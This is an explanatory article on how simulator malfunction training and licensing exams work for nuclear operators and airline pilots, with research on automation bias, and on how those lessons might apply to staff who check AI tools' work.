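# Simulator malfunction training in aviation and nuclear control rooms, and its use for staff who rely on AI tools

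## What malfunction training is and why operators need it

In malfunction training, an instructor inserts *malfunctions* (failures of equipment, an instrument or automation) into a simulation, and trainees practise handling them. Regulators require airline pilots and nuclear control-room operators to do this before they qualify and at fixed intervals afterwards. The repeated training is called *recurrent training* in aviation and *requalification* in nuclear rules. Pilots practise in a replica cockpit, and nuclear operators practise in a *full-scope simulator*, a replica of a whole control room driven by a real-time model of the plant. The instructor uses a separate console, the *instructor station*, to start, time and combine malfunctions and to freeze and replay the simulation.

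Office staff who use AI tools are in a similar position, because they are responsible for work that a machine has largely done and sometimes gets wrong. Whether the same kind of training would help them depends on what it achieves where it is already used.

### One failed sensor

The *Simulator Guide* for Unit 3 of the Millstone power station in Connecticut, a script from December 2021, shows how an instructor stages a failure. Plant staff wrote it for a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensing examination, but an instructor would stage the failure in much the same way in training.

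The simulated reactor is running at full power. At the lead examiner's signal, the instructor triggers a malfunction that raises one pressure sensor's reading to 2,500 pounds per square inch, while the true pressure is about 2,250. The sensor is in the pressurizer, the vessel that keeps the reactor's cooling water under enough pressure to stop it boiling. The automatic controller relies on this sensor, so it opens spray valves and the real pressure begins to fall. The reactor operator should notice the open valves, announce the problem aloud, take the controller out of automatic, close the valves and switch on the heaters to raise the pressure again. The supervisor then turns to the written procedure for failed instruments, and the crew disconnect the bad sensor, select a working one and put the controller back in automatic. If anyone phones for a technician, the instructor plays the person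 who answers.

Later in the same ninety minutes, a relief valve sticks open. Closing the backup valve behind it is one of the script's two *critical tasks*, which are actions, set before the exercise, that the crew must complete within a stated limit to keep the plant safe. For the backup valve, the limit is a numbered step in the emergency procedure rather than a set time.

Crews do not always notice a false instrument reading. In 2006 researchers at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway ran fourteen crews of licensed operators through a set of simulated accidents, and the NRC later published the design. In one accident a tube broke inside a steam generator, where the reactor's hot water boils a separate supply of water for the turbine. The crew had to lower the reactor's pressure by opening a relief valve. When they ordered the valve shut, it stayed slightly open. The position light correctly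 showed "open" for seven crews but falsely showed "closed" for the other seven. A crew with the false light could still have worked out that there was a leak, because the pressure did not recover as it should and the tank that collects the valve's discharge grew hotter and fuller. Each crew had five minutes to order the backup valve shut.

In *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* (2016), all seven crews with the false light missed the time limit, and none of the seven with the true light did. The sample was small and the scenarios were unusually hard. The researchers built the scenarios to test methods for predicting human error, not to test training, and several of the time limits were stricter than a plant's own safety analysis would typically use. Even so, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, because the two groups were designed to differ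 only in the light.

After each run, the Halden researchers interviewed the crew phase by phase. A training debrief covers similar ground, and a crew that believed the light may first learn of the leak there. The instructor's comment form in a 2008 NRC scenario guide has space for strengths and areas for improvement, followed by the heading "What Happened?"

### Startle and surprise

*Startle* is the brief, involuntary stress reaction to a sudden, intense event, such as a loud bang. *Surprise* is the mismatch between what a person expected and what is happening, and it lasts until the situation makes sense. People in aviation often use the words interchangeably, according to *Airline Pilots’ Perceived Operational Benefit of a Startle and Surprise*, although either reaction can occur without the other. The leaking valve at Halden could surprise a crew without startling anyone, because the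 pressure behaved unexpectedly but there was no bang.

Surprise does much of its harm by affecting what people pay attention to. They look for confirmation of the explanation they already have in mind and stop seeking information that might overturn it. Most surprises in a cockpit are harmless, but the troublesome ones tend to involve conflicting cues, as when the automation does something unexpected or a complicated failure has no clear cause.

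The difference between startle and surprise matters to instructors. A loud noise will startle a pilot even if they know which exercise is scheduled. Trainees are surprised only if they don't know what is coming, which is much harder to arrange in a programme that everyone repeats every year.

### Four kinds of failure

Failures also differ in how obvious they are. The control-room examples below come from the Halden scenarios and a companion study in the United States. The office examples are set at an imagined insurer whose staff assess claims with an AI tool.

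| Kind of failure | Cockpit | Control room | AI-assisted office |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system stops | A display goes blank | The main pumps that feed the steam generators shut down | The tool returns an error message |
| It hands control back | The autopilot disconnects | A power panel fails, and the crew must run the control rods and pressurizer by hand | The tool passes an unclear claim to a member of staff |
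| It shows a false value | A blocked probe produces a wrong airspeed | A light shows "closed" for a leaking valve | The tool copies the wrong sum from a repair invoice |
| It gives plausible but wrong advice | A performance calculator gives take-off speeds for the wrong weight | The plant computer shows no cooling emergency when there is one | The tool recommends paying a claim that the policy excludes, with a fluent reason |

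A blank display or a disconnecting autopilot is easy to notice, and the hard part is deciding what to do next. A false value or a bad recommendation looks normal, so people have to detect the failure before they can respond. A hidden failure can also cause an obvious one. On Air France 447, which crashed in 2009, false airspeed readings led the autopilot to disconnect.

False values have misled operators in real plants too. In one accident the NRC analysed, a relief valve's indicator showed the position the control system had demanded, not the valve's actual position. The operators did not realise the valve was open.

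A false reading seems to do more harm when the crew's next decision depends on it. In another Halden scenario, the steam generators had lost their water supply. Under the procedure, crews had to start emergency cooling, by pumping water into the reactor and releasing it through relief valves, once the level in two of the three generators fell below 12 per cent. The researchers held two of the gauges slightly above 12 per cent while the generators ran dry, and weakened a pump that might have helped. Seven of ten crews started the emergency cooling too late, though all seven started it within 25 minutes of the generators running dry. Without the two added faults, none of the ten was late.

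In the American study, a flow gauge falsely showed that a backup pump was delivering water, and the plant computer's safety display, which used that reading, gave no warning. All four crews still started the emergency cooling in time. That decision depended on the level gauges, which were correct. The two studies used different crews, simulators and time limits, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the result with the valve light, where the false reading was again the one the procedure relied on.

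Researchers have names for trusting a machine too much. *Complacency* is checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. *Automation bias* is the tendency to let an automated aid's output replace one's own checking and judgement, and it leads to two kinds of error. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the aid did not report it, as any American crew that relied on the silent safety display would have done. A *commission error* is following an aid's wrong advice, as when the insurer's staff pay the excluded claim. People can also trust a machine too little, which Parasuraman and Riley called *disuse*. They named false alarms as a common cause.

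### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge explained why experienced professionals need to practise handling malfunctions even though they work with the equipment every day. Later writers keep returning to her explanation. Bainbridge was a psychologist at University College London, and she wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck.

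She argued that the designer may regard the operator as unreliable and automate as much as possible. The operator is then left with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer may have given little thought to supporting. Broadly, the operator must monitor the automatic system and take over, or call someone who can, when it goes wrong.

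Taking over from an automatic controller requires physical skill, which decays without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects. After years of watching an automatic controller, an experienced operator may have become like an inexperienced one. If the operator has to step in, something is probably wrong with the process, so the job requires more skill than usual.

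Taking over also requires two kinds of knowledge that Bainbridge distinguished. The first kind is long-term knowledge of how the plant behaves. Operators can recall it easily only if they use it often, and they develop it only through use and feedback, so classroom teaching without exercises is not enough. She reported a worry that the first operators of automated plants were relying on skills they had gained under manual control, which later operators would never acquire. The second kind is knowledge of what the plant is doing now. Operators of manual plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who must take over suddenly has no time to do this and acts on minimal information.

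Monitoring is also difficult. Laboratory studies of vigilance had found that even motivated people cannot keep effective watch for much more than half an hour when very little happens. Alarms can replace constant watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Keeping a written log does not solve the problem, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the process is beyond control, which is one reason she wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". And if a computer makes the decisions because it makes them better than people do, the person supervising it has no good basis for rejecting one.

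She recommended that operators take hands-on control during each shift or, where that is impractical, practice on a simulator. She warned against making the real computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would then stop trusting it. A simulator avoids this problem because the failures happen away from the working plant. The problem may remain with *seeded errors*, which are wrong outputs deliberately placed among an AI tool's normal outputs to see whether staff catch them.

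The paper bases its argument on other people's studies and contains no new experiment. Parts of it also apply poorly to office work. Reviewing a draft contract, for example, involves no delicate control movements, and the reviewer can usually stop and think. Bainbridge considered people impressive problem solvers when time is not short. Her points about unused knowledge and about supervising a machine that outperforms its supervisor apply much better. The blog post *AI and the ironies of automation* applies her paper to office workers who oversee AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. The post is a practitioner's commentary, not a study of such workers.

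### Failures that nobody has rehearsed

Bainbridge also acknowledged a limit to her own remedy, which is that "Unknown faults cannot be simulated". She concluded that training should teach general strategies more than specific responses, and she found it ironic to drill operators in following instructions and then rely on them for intelligence. The Halden researchers later saw a similar problem in some operators, who followed a procedure exactly even when it conflicted with goals they understood well, and waited for conditions to get worse until the written criterion was met.

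The value of malfunction training depends on whether rehearsing failures prepares people for failures they have not rehearsed. If it does not, the training helps only with the malfunctions on the instructor's list. It could even do harm through *negative training*, practice that teaches a response that is wrong in the real situation.

The Halden crews' home plant drilled them twice a year on a broken steam-generator tube. When that accident occurred alone, one of the fourteen crews failed to identify and isolate the damaged generator within the 20-minute limit. When a broken steam line and failed radiation instruments accompanied it, seven failed to do so within 25 minutes. Most crews said in interviews that they had trained on all the events, but not in that combination. The combined accident was also harder for anyone to diagnose, and no untrained crews took part for comparison, so the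 result doesn't show how much of the increase in failures came from the combination being unfamiliar.

Other evidence is mixed. In an earlier NRC study of 38 simulator runs, operators several times reasoned their way through problems that their procedures did not fully address. Gardini, Chiavelli and colleagues (2022) warn that pilots surprised by an unexpected event may fail to recognise it and react, although training can improve their responses. The least encouraging findings are about automated aids. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments, simple practice does not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias in either experts or beginners.

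## Nuclear control rooms: simulator failures required by law since Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. In May 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published an action plan that included a task to improve training simulators. According to the NRC's *Task I.A.4*, a history of that work, the agency wanted operators to become better at diagnosis and wanted training realistic enough to cover complicated accidents in which several failures and errors combine.

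Brookhaven National Laboratory, in a study for the NRC, found the simulators then in use acceptable only when the simulated plant was running close to normal. They were notably poor at representing the mixture of steam and water that can form in the cooling system when a reactor loses pressure.

### How simulators became compulsory

Few plants had a simulator of their own. In April 1981 the NRC issued guidance endorsing an industry standard for simulators, ANSI/ANS-3.5. The standard called for a simulator to closely match its "reference plant", but that did not have to be the plant where the trainees worked.

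Giving each site its own simulator would be expensive, so analysts at Pacific Northwest Laboratory estimated the costs and benefits for the NRC. Because no studies linked operators' error rates to simulator realism, the analysts relied on engineering judgement and assumed that better simulators would cut errors by 30 per cent, which would make a core melt about 16 per cent less likely. They put the cost of 62 new simulators, including upkeep over the plants' remaining lives, at about $1 billion. The NRC gave the work high priority and judged that no reasonable error in the cost estimates would change that ranking, though the estimated benefit still depended on the untested 30 per cent assumption.

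The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) at first planned to review each simulator against its guidance. That was no longer enough after the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 directed the agency to set requirements for operating tests on simulators. In March 1987 the NRC rewrote much of Part 55 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which covers operators' licences.

Until then, the NRC had not regarded simulator experience as necessarily equivalent to experience in a plant, as it later explained in the Federal Register (2001). The 1987 rule required every licence applicant to take an operating test partly in the plant and partly on a simulator. Either the NRC had to approve the simulator, or the plant's owner had to certify it as a replica of that plant's control room. Owners had until May 1991 to comply, and eventually every licensed power plant had a replica.

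The 1987 rule still required applicants to make five significant changes to the power or reactivity of the real reactor, not just a simulator. (Reactivity is, roughly, how strongly the chain reaction tends to grow or die away.) In *Rulemaking Plan for Changes to 10 CFR Part 55*, William Travers (1999), then the NRC's executive director for operations, reported that some owners had difficulty finding opportunities for the five changes, and that a plant restarting after a long shutdown had to keep pausing while operators took turns at the controls.

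In 2001 the NRC allowed applicants to make the five changes on a simulator, on two conditions. The simulator had to reproduce the reactor's most recent fuel load, and the exercise had to follow the plant's procedures and the approved script. The agency cited better technology and 14 years of successful use. It also stopped requiring owners to certify their simulators and send in test reports every four years, because the reports had proved of little value. Owners must still test their simulators, correct the faults they find and keep the results for four years.

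The industry standard changed over the same period, according to the foreword to its 2018 edition (American Nuclear Society, 2019). The first edition, in 1979, covered what a plant should look for when acquiring a simulator. The 1981 and 1985 editions added detail on specifications and testing. From 1993 the standard tied simulator testing more closely to training, and in 1998 it introduced testing a simulator by running the training scenarios themselves. The 2009 edition added a check against real events at the plant.

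The society's working group also justified relying on simulators with an argument similar to Bainbridge's. Many plants now run steadily from one refuelling to the next, so their operators get less of the experience that less reliable plants once provided.

The 2018 edition dropped the standard's list of malfunctions because some could not happen in newer reactor designs and the working group thought separate lists for each design would be unwieldy. Under that edition, plants choose malfunctions by analysing what their operators need to learn. This lets a plant match its training to its own risks, but it also removes a minimum common to all plants. The change does not automatically apply to every simulator, because the NRC expects each plant to follow the one edition it has committed to.

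The working group considered adding very long accidents, such as the one at Fukushima in 2011, but decided they were outside the standard's scope. Plants may still use their simulators to practise for them.

### Injecting a malfunction

Staff normally plan the failures and load them into the simulator before the crew arrive. The Millstone script, prepared for an NRC examination, has a table that lists each malfunction with the trigger that starts it, any delay after the trigger, the ramp time (how gradually it develops) and the severity (how far it goes). The failed pressure sensor, for example, is on trigger 2, and its reading climbs to 2,500 pounds per square inch over 30 seconds instead of jumping there.

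Another trigger raises the vibration readings on three of the turbine's bearings and shuts the turbine down 30 seconds later, a delay that can give the crew some warning. Some malfunctions need no trigger because they are present from the start. For example, the script disables the reactor's automatic shutdown, and the fault stays hidden until the reactor should shut down and doesn't. The crew's own actions trigger other failures, such as safety valves on the steam generators that stick open when the operators shut the reactor down by hand.

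The instructor can create a false indication by failing a sensor, and any automatic controller that uses the sensor will also act on the false value. If the simulator has no suitable ready-made malfunction, the instructor can use an *override* to fail the indicators for a piece of equipment, so that the equipment appears to be out of action.

In Revision 12 of its *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors* (NUREG-1021), published in September 2021, the NRC advises that a fixed timetable for malfunctions is often less valid than starting them when the plant reaches a certain condition or the operators take a certain action. If malfunctions come too close together, the second can hide the effects of the first. If they are too far apart, the crew can only wait for the next one, which is itself stressful. The examiner also needs a way to signal to the instructor without the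 crew noticing.

An examiner learns little from a sudden failure, such as a pipe bursting without warning, because operators can do little at first except watch. The NRC recommends including early signs where realistic, such as strong vibration before a pump fails. An instructor can also start a small leak and hold it steady to see whether the crew account for it in everything else they do.

Combinations of failures have to be credible too. A scenario may include several failed pumps or instruments, because this sometimes happens in real plants, but it should not include breaks in several separate pipes unless something links them, such as an earthquake. The instructor also may not alter the plant model to make a scenario more dramatic, for example by increasing the heat the reactor gives off after shutdown.

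Some accidents unfold too slowly for a training session, so the instructor may speed up part of the simulation or skip ahead. In one example, a reactor has lost its main power supplies, and the simulation skips more than 21 hours to the point where the crew must act before the batteries fail. The examiner has to tell the crew about the jump and what has changed. Otherwise they could waste time wondering whether their instruments were wrong, or come away with a false idea of how fast the plant responds.

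### Testing the simulator against the plant

A simulator can teach operators the wrong lesson. If it always sounds an alarm that the real plant lacks, they might learn to wait for it. The NRC's *Nuclear Power Plant Simulation Facilities*, a procedure for inspectors, therefore requires the simulator to raise an alarm or take an automatic action if, and only if, the plant would do so in the same circumstances.

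The rule still lets instructors insert false readings. When an instructor simulates a sensor failure, the alarms connected to that sensor should respond as they would if it failed in the real plant.

Inspectors also check that readings move in the right direction after a malfunction. The requirement is fairly loose, since a simulated pressure could fall much too slowly and still pass, but it may be the best check available for severe accidents. In written answers to industry questions from 2003 and 2004, the NRC accepted that detailed comparisons might not be practical deep into an emergency. Where there were no data from a real event or a prediction, it expected experts to confirm at least the direction of the main readings and the presence or absence of alarms. NRC staff strongly suspected that some plants were omitting at least one of these basic checks.

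Plants test the simulator's steady running and its response to a standard set of disturbances once per fuel cycle. A plant that uses scenario-based testing also runs each scenario before using it for training or an examination, and records whether the expected alarms occurred and whether any unexpected ones did. After a real plant event that yields useful data, staff check whether the simulator can reproduce it. Inspectors review a sample of these tests and checks, including at least five malfunction tests if the plant tests malfunctions separately. The NRC allows about 40 hours on site for the inspection.

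Even a well-maintained simulator can differ from its plant. Travers observed that a typical simulator might combine the plant's current characteristics with some that were out of date and others that anticipated planned changes. If a new computer model shows that the old one was seriously wrong, the NRC expects the plant to assess how much the error affected its operators' training and to retrain them if necessary.

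An unplanned simulator failure during a licensing examination stops the test. The NRC's examples include readings that nobody can explain and an unintended malfunction that leads applicants away from the planned scenario. The chief examiner must then decide whether the problem affected anyone's performance.

### What the licensing examination contains

The two main kinds of licence are for reactor operators, who work the controls, and senior reactor operators, who may also direct the crew. Applicants for either licence take a written examination and an operating test, and the NRC runs the operating test even when the plant's staff have written it. In the walk-through part, applicants carry out individual tasks, some out in the plant. In the simulator part, they work as a crew through scenarios of about 60 to 90 minutes each, normally with one examiner assigned to each applicant.

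The NRC sets targets for what a scenario should contain. An *abnormal event* is a fault that the crew handle with the plant's procedures for unusual conditions. A *major transient* is a disturbance serious enough to shut down the reactor or start a safety system, at which point the crew turn to the emergency procedures. The crew use *contingency procedures* when an essential safety function is seriously threatened or the plant has badly deteriorated.

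| Feature | NRC target per scenario | Millstone script |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal events | 2–4 | 3 |
| Major transients | 1–2 | 1 |
| Malfunctions after emergency procedures begin | 1–2 | 2 |
| Emergency procedures that require substantial action | 1–2 | 1 |
| Contingency procedures that require substantial action | At least 1 across the set of scenarios | 1 |
| Critical tasks set in advance | At least 2 | 2 |

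The chief examiner may accept a scenario outside most of these targets after recording the reasons, but the minimum of two critical tasks is fixed. The numbers are only a rough guide to difficulty, because two scenarios with the same counts can differ greatly. In the NRC's view, difficulty depends mostly on how much analysis the events require and how many actions the crew must take.

Each applicant for a reactor operator's licence must also respond to at least four instrument or component failures and at least two major transients over the whole simulator test. At least once, the applicant must take manual control of a normally automatic function, for example by starting a pump that has failed to start itself. Every applicant therefore has to show the skill that Bainbridge expected automation to erode, although doing so once provides little practice.

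Only visible actions count towards most of these minimums, because the NRC wants evidence that applicants can work the equipment themselves. Telephoning a colleague to close a valve does not count, and neither does confirming that automation has handled a fault, such as when a digital controller rejects a faulty input.

At least one malfunction has to affect the emergency itself. For example, losing the only available pump during a small leak forces the crew to find another approach, whereas losing one of several pumps after a large pipe breaks may not change what they do.

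The NRC also advises scenario writers not to let one event completely mask the symptoms of another, because the crew might miss the second event and leave the examiner with no response to assess. This makes sense for an examination that has to cover a set range of skills, but crews may pass without ever facing a scenario like the one at Halden, where other failures obscured a broken steam-generator tube.

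### Setting a critical task

A critical task must matter to safety, for example by restoring a safety function, forming an essential part of the emergency strategy or preventing a new threat to the plant. Taking over from an automatic safety system qualifies only if the system has failed to start. If the manual controls have also failed and no action could succeed, there is no critical task.

The NRC also requires four features:

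- an expected signal that the task is due, such as an alarm or a step in a procedure
- feedback, so that at least one crew member can see the effect of acting or failing to act
- a way to succeed with the equipment still working in the scenario
- a measurable standard, including a limit beyond which the crew have failed.

The limit is easy to get wrong. The NRC's example is an instruction to start a pump if pressure falls below 1,400 pounds per square inch. An operator who waited until the pressure reached zero would still have followed it, so the writer must also state how low the pressure may go. The best limits are points where the situation changes in kind, such as the loss of a safety function or the need to switch to a different emergency strategy. Writers can also use a reasonable length of time if the chief examiner and the plant agree on it.

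These requirements exclude some important tasks. Understanding what a reading means and observing that the plant has responded as expected cannot be critical tasks, because an examiner cannot measure either objectively during a scenario. Declaring the official level of an emergency doesn't qualify either, because applicants get no feedback from the simulation on whether they chose the right one. An examiner can therefore grade the action an applicant takes after noticing a false reading, but not the noticing itself. This makes critical tasks hard to use for office staff whose main job is to spot an AI tool's mistakes.

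### The Millstone scenario, event by event

The Millstone script was for a re-examination, and its checklist counts events only for the supervisor. The crew take over a plant at full power with one pump out of service because of an oil leak. The script gives them time to read the shift report and look over the panels before anything happens.

**Event 1.** An alarm signals a loss of control power. A plant worker, played by the instructor, reports that the breaker for a small drain pump has tripped. The alarm procedure refers the supervisor to the plant's rules on electrical supplies, but none of them applies. The supervisor has to remember that the plant relies on this pump to help detect leaks from the reactor's cooling system, and to find the right rule within five minutes. The equipment problem is trivial, and the event mainly tests what the supervisor knows.

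In Event 2, the pressure sensor reads falsely high, and the crew deal with the spray valves as described earlier. The supervisor then has about five minutes to work out which of the plant's operating limits the failed sensor affects.

**Event 3.** Air begins leaking into the condenser, which turns used steam back into water. The crew must reduce power if the pressure inside it rises above 5 inches of mercury. The instructor starts with a large leak, then adjusts it by hand to keep the pressure just below that limit, so that the crew have time to look for the cause. Workers sent to investigate report that everything they check is normal, and the crew never learn the cause. Once the lead examiner has seen enough, the instructor makes the leak worse, and the crew have to reduce reactor power towards 75 per cent.

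**Event 4.** The turbine vibrates and shuts down. The reactor should then shut down too, but the automatic system and the first manual switch both fail. An operator has to use a second switch on another panel.

**Event 5.** For a few seconds, the reactor has been producing heat with no turbine to use the steam, so pressure rises and the safety valves on all four steam generators open. The valves then stick open, and the escaping steam cools the reactor too quickly. The crew work through two emergency procedures before they reach the contingency procedure for this situation. Their critical task is to cut the water supply to 100 gallons a minute for each generator, because too much cold water would needlessly strain the reactor's cooling system. They cannot cut it further while the water levels are low, because each generator needs at least that much.

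In Event 6, a relief valve on the pressurizer also sticks open, and the other critical task is to close the backup valve behind it. The relief valve might not open if an operator shuts the reactor down very quickly. In that case the instructor follows the script and forces it open, so the crew still has to do the task.

**Event 7.** A valve on a drain line from one steam generator fails to close. The supervisor has to send a worker to close a different valve by hand. The instructor freezes the simulation and ends the exercise once the crew have stopped all but one of the pumps that add water to the reactor.

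Only the second of the seven events depends on a false reading, and the open spray valves reveal it. The NRC script lists no false position light for the stuck relief valve, so its crew face much the same situation as the Halden crews whose light was correct. The script tests whether a crew can close the valve when the panel correctly shows it open, but it provides little evidence of what they would do if the light were wrong.

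A scenario writer could, with some care, include a false indicator light under the NRC's criteria. At Halden, the pressure and the warming tank still gave the crews feedback. The requirement for a signal that the task is due would be harder to meet, because a crew that checked the valve as the procedure instructed would see a light showing "closed".

### Grading

During the scenario, examiners write down what each applicant does and when. They ask few questions while the applicant is operating the plant and save the rest for afterwards, preferably when the simulation is frozen. Supervisors then have to explain how the plant's operating limits applied to each event, without any hint about which events mattered. The simulator's record of the plant's readings supplements the examiners' notes.

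The examiners meet as soon as the scenario ends. They check whether each applicant dealt with the required number of events and whether the critical tasks were completed. Because a scenario writer cannot foresee every mistake, the examiners may also add critical tasks at this point. If an applicant did something unexpected that endangered the plant, avoiding that action becomes a critical task, even if the crew later corrected the error.

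The NRC's separate category for other serious errors includes causing a reactor shutdown that a correct response would have avoided and unintentionally changing the reactor's power by more than 10 per cent. Deliberately reducing power as a precaution does not count against applicants, who might otherwise hesitate to take the safer course.

When a colleague corrects an applicant's error, examiners still grade the applicant on what would have happened without the correction. This rule is reasonable for deciding whether an individual deserves a licence, since the colleague may not be there next time. It would be a poor way to judge a crew's safety, because catching one another's mistakes is part of the crew's job.

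In the walk-through part, an applicant who completes a task correctly may still fail it if their answers to follow-up questions reveal a severe lack of understanding. Applicants must perform satisfactorily on at least 80 per cent of the tasks to pass this part of the test. The chief examiner reviews each examiner's recommendation, and the examiner must fully document the basis for any failure.

### Keeping scenarios unfamiliar

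An applicant who recognises a scenario may remember the answer instead of working it out. The NRC therefore requires every scenario in a licensing examination to be new or significantly modified. At least two events in each scenario must not have appeared in the plant's previous two licensing examinations, although an old event counts as new if it requires different actions. An event from the plant's own practice examination may appear only if applicants must respond to it in a significantly different way.

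Writers also have to keep applicants from predicting how a scenario will end. If a small leak in a steam-generator tube always came before a complete break, applicants would prepare for the break as soon as they saw the leak. The NRC tells writers to vary these early signs and the plant's starting condition, and to begin some scenarios at low power.

Several crews may be given the same exam scenario only if they take it on the same day, and staff keep them apart until all have finished. The instructor also clears the recorders so that nobody can read the previous crew's results. The NRC publishes old scenarios, but waits two years before releasing those from initial examinations.

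The NRC acknowledges that operators expect something to go wrong during a simulator examination, which is why it advises against long gaps between malfunctions. A new scenario can keep them from knowing which failure is coming, but it cannot reproduce a quiet night shift on which nobody expects one.

### Requalification

Licensed operators return to the simulator throughout their careers. Part 55 lists 27 kinds of operation and malfunction for their requalification training, which includes an annual examination with simulator scenarios. NRC inspectors review each plant's requalification programme every two years. If they find that a simulator does not behave as the plant would, the owner cannot use it for requalification training until it is suitable again.

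When the NRC conducts a requalification examination itself, it uses critical tasks mainly to judge the crew, whereas in a licensing examination they help to judge each applicant. The scenarios must require operators to put the plant's emergency plan into effect and should continue until the crew have met all the objectives.

Some of those objectives come from the plant's own training programme, but the NRC advises against limiting the examination to topics from the latest training cycle. This makes recent rehearsal less of an advantage, but it does not guarantee practice with unfamiliar combinations of failures, such as the one the Halden crews faced.

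## Airline simulators before 2009

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, began letting simulators replace the aircraft in training two decades before the NRC let applicants make their five power changes on a simulator. Airlines had long used simulators to supplement training flights. In 1980, a new rule let them use a good enough simulator for up to all of the training, testing and checking that the FAA required (FAA, 2006). A pilot could then qualify without flying the aeroplane, so a flaw in the simulator might go unnoticed until the pilot was carrying passengers.

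### How the FAA qualified a simulator

The FAA (2008) set out its tests for full flight simulators in Part 60 of the aviation regulations, which sorted them into four levels, A to D. Levels A and B needed a cockpit that moved in at least three ways (pitching, rolling and moving up and down) and responded within 300 milliseconds of when the real aeroplane would. Levels C and D needed all six kinds of motion and a response within 150 milliseconds. Level D also needed a more detailed aerodynamic model, including how the aeroplane behaves in a *sideslip*, when it moves partly sideways through the air.

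At every level, the simulator had to match measurements from a real aeroplane. For one test, a flight-test crew cut an engine during take-off at close to maximum weight and recorded the climb to at least 200 feet. The airline then repeated the manoeuvre in the simulator. The simulator's airspeed had to stay within 3 knots of the recording, its height within 20 feet, its heading within 3 degrees and its angle of bank within 2 degrees. These limits are far stricter than the NRC's check that readings move in the right direction after a malfunction. The FAA also prohibited tuning the model to be accurate only at the points tested. If computers helped fly the aeroplane, the simulator also had to match flights in which they gave the pilot less help than usual.

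An FAA pilot also flew the simulator to judge whether it reproduced each training task. The agency normally returned every year for about four hours, repeated 8 to 15 of the measured tests, and spent most of the time flying the simulator.

Simulators that qualified before 30 October 2007 were exempt from the new standards, so many in use in 2009 had passed older tests. European regulators had a parallel standard with the same four levels. An amendment to Part 60, the FAA's *Flight Simulation Training Device Initial and Continuing Qualification and Use*, brought the American tests closer to international ones.

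### Outside normal flight

The tests showed little about how a simulator would behave in extreme conditions. After a crash in 2001, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, reported in *In-Flight Separation of Vertical Stabilizer* (2004) that aircraft manufacturers had supplied no flight-test data for the steepest banks and pitch angles that airlines were practising. The FAA therefore could not check the simulators in those conditions, and it set no aerodynamic limits beyond which a simulator stopped being valid. It left airlines to decide whether their simulators were good enough.

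In 1997 Airbus's chief test pilot warned in an internal letter that training simulators were "particularly inaccurate for large sideslip angles". The manufacturers wanted simulator exercises to stop at the stall warning. In a stall, the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift. American Airlines did not practise full stalls because its simulators could not reproduce them. The FAA did not add standards for simulating full stalls until 2016.

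### What instructors could fail, and what they had to

Part 60 required controls that let the instructor insert every abnormal or emergency condition in the airline's approved training programme. To simulate an engine failure, the instructor chooses the engine and the moment, often when the aircraft reaches a particular speed on the runway. The engine's thrust falls and the nose swings towards that side. The pilot has to stop the swing with the *rudder*, the hinged panel on the tail fin that the pedals move. Just after take-off this can take full rudder, because the other engine is at high power and the rudder is less effective at low speed.

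The instructor can fail an airspeed source by blocking one of the simulated probes, which sends a wrong speed to a display and to any automation that relies on the probe. The crew have to notice the mismatch, compare the displays and fly by pitch and engine power if they cannot tell which speed is right.

The instructor can also disconnect the autopilot, so the crew must fly by hand, or leave it engaged and fail something else. An autopilot compensating for a failed engine may hide how much control the aeroplane now needs. Bainbridge worried about this kind of masking.

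Recurrent checks gave some of these failures much more attention than others. An engine failure on take-off was a standard part of the proficiency check, and pilots practised engine failures extensively. In 1995 the FAA issued guidance on "selected event training", meaning voluntary practice in hazards that its rules did not specifically cover. The examples listed by the NTSB include full stalls, banks of more than 90 degrees and a false stall warning as the nose lifts for take-off. Only the false warning involves an instrument that misleads the crew, and airlines could leave it out.

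Simulator time was also limited. In 2001, American Airlines' Airbus A300 pilots had two four-hour simulator sessions every nine months. These had to cover the required manoeuvres and anything else the airline wanted to teach.

### The case for a predictable check

When a proficiency check uses the same manoeuvres each time, pilots can soon predict most of it. They know that an engine will fail on take-off and can review the procedure the night before.

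Testing pilots on standard manoeuvres makes their results easier to compare. A pilot who fails a check can lose their job, and an examiner who gives two pilots different malfunctions cannot easily tell whether the worse result is due to the pilot or the scenario. Standard manoeuvres also let an airline compare its pilots from year to year and see whether a skill is fading. The simulator is most trustworthy for these manoeuvres, because engineers have compared it with a real aeroplane performing them.

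Warning crews about an engine failure on take-off may not make the check much less realistic, because they normally talk through that failure before a real take-off and already half expect it. Even with a warning, they still have to keep the aeroplane straight, and they have a few seconds to respond. The aim of practice is to make that response automatic.

The defence is much weaker for a false airspeed reading. The hard part is noticing that something is wrong and working out what, and a pilot who knows which exercise comes next already knows the fault. A test that is fair for other skills can therefore leave diagnosis almost untested.

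### A whole flight in the simulator

One reform was *line-oriented flight training* (LOFT), in which a crew fly a complete trip in the simulator without being told beforehand what will go wrong. *Line-Oriented Flight Training*, an aviation-safety reference article, describes the trip as a flight from one airport to another in real time, with emphasis on communication, management and leadership.

In LOFT, a small failure can become a demanding exercise without the instructor adding anything dramatic. If a generator fails soon after take-off on a conventional check, the crew completes the procedure and the instructor moves on to the next manoeuvre. In LOFT, the crew must also decide whether to continue, turn back or divert, and a poor decision can leave them short of fuel or facing bad weather an hour later.

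Airlines could already replace a proficiency check with at least four hours of suitable simulator training. The FAA's *Line-Oriented Flight Training Programs* (1978), the first edition of Advisory Circular 120-35, explained how a line-oriented programme could qualify. The third edition, *Line Operational Simulations* (1990), added *special purpose operational training*, for practising particular skills, and *line operational evaluation*, which uses a simulated flight to assess a crew.

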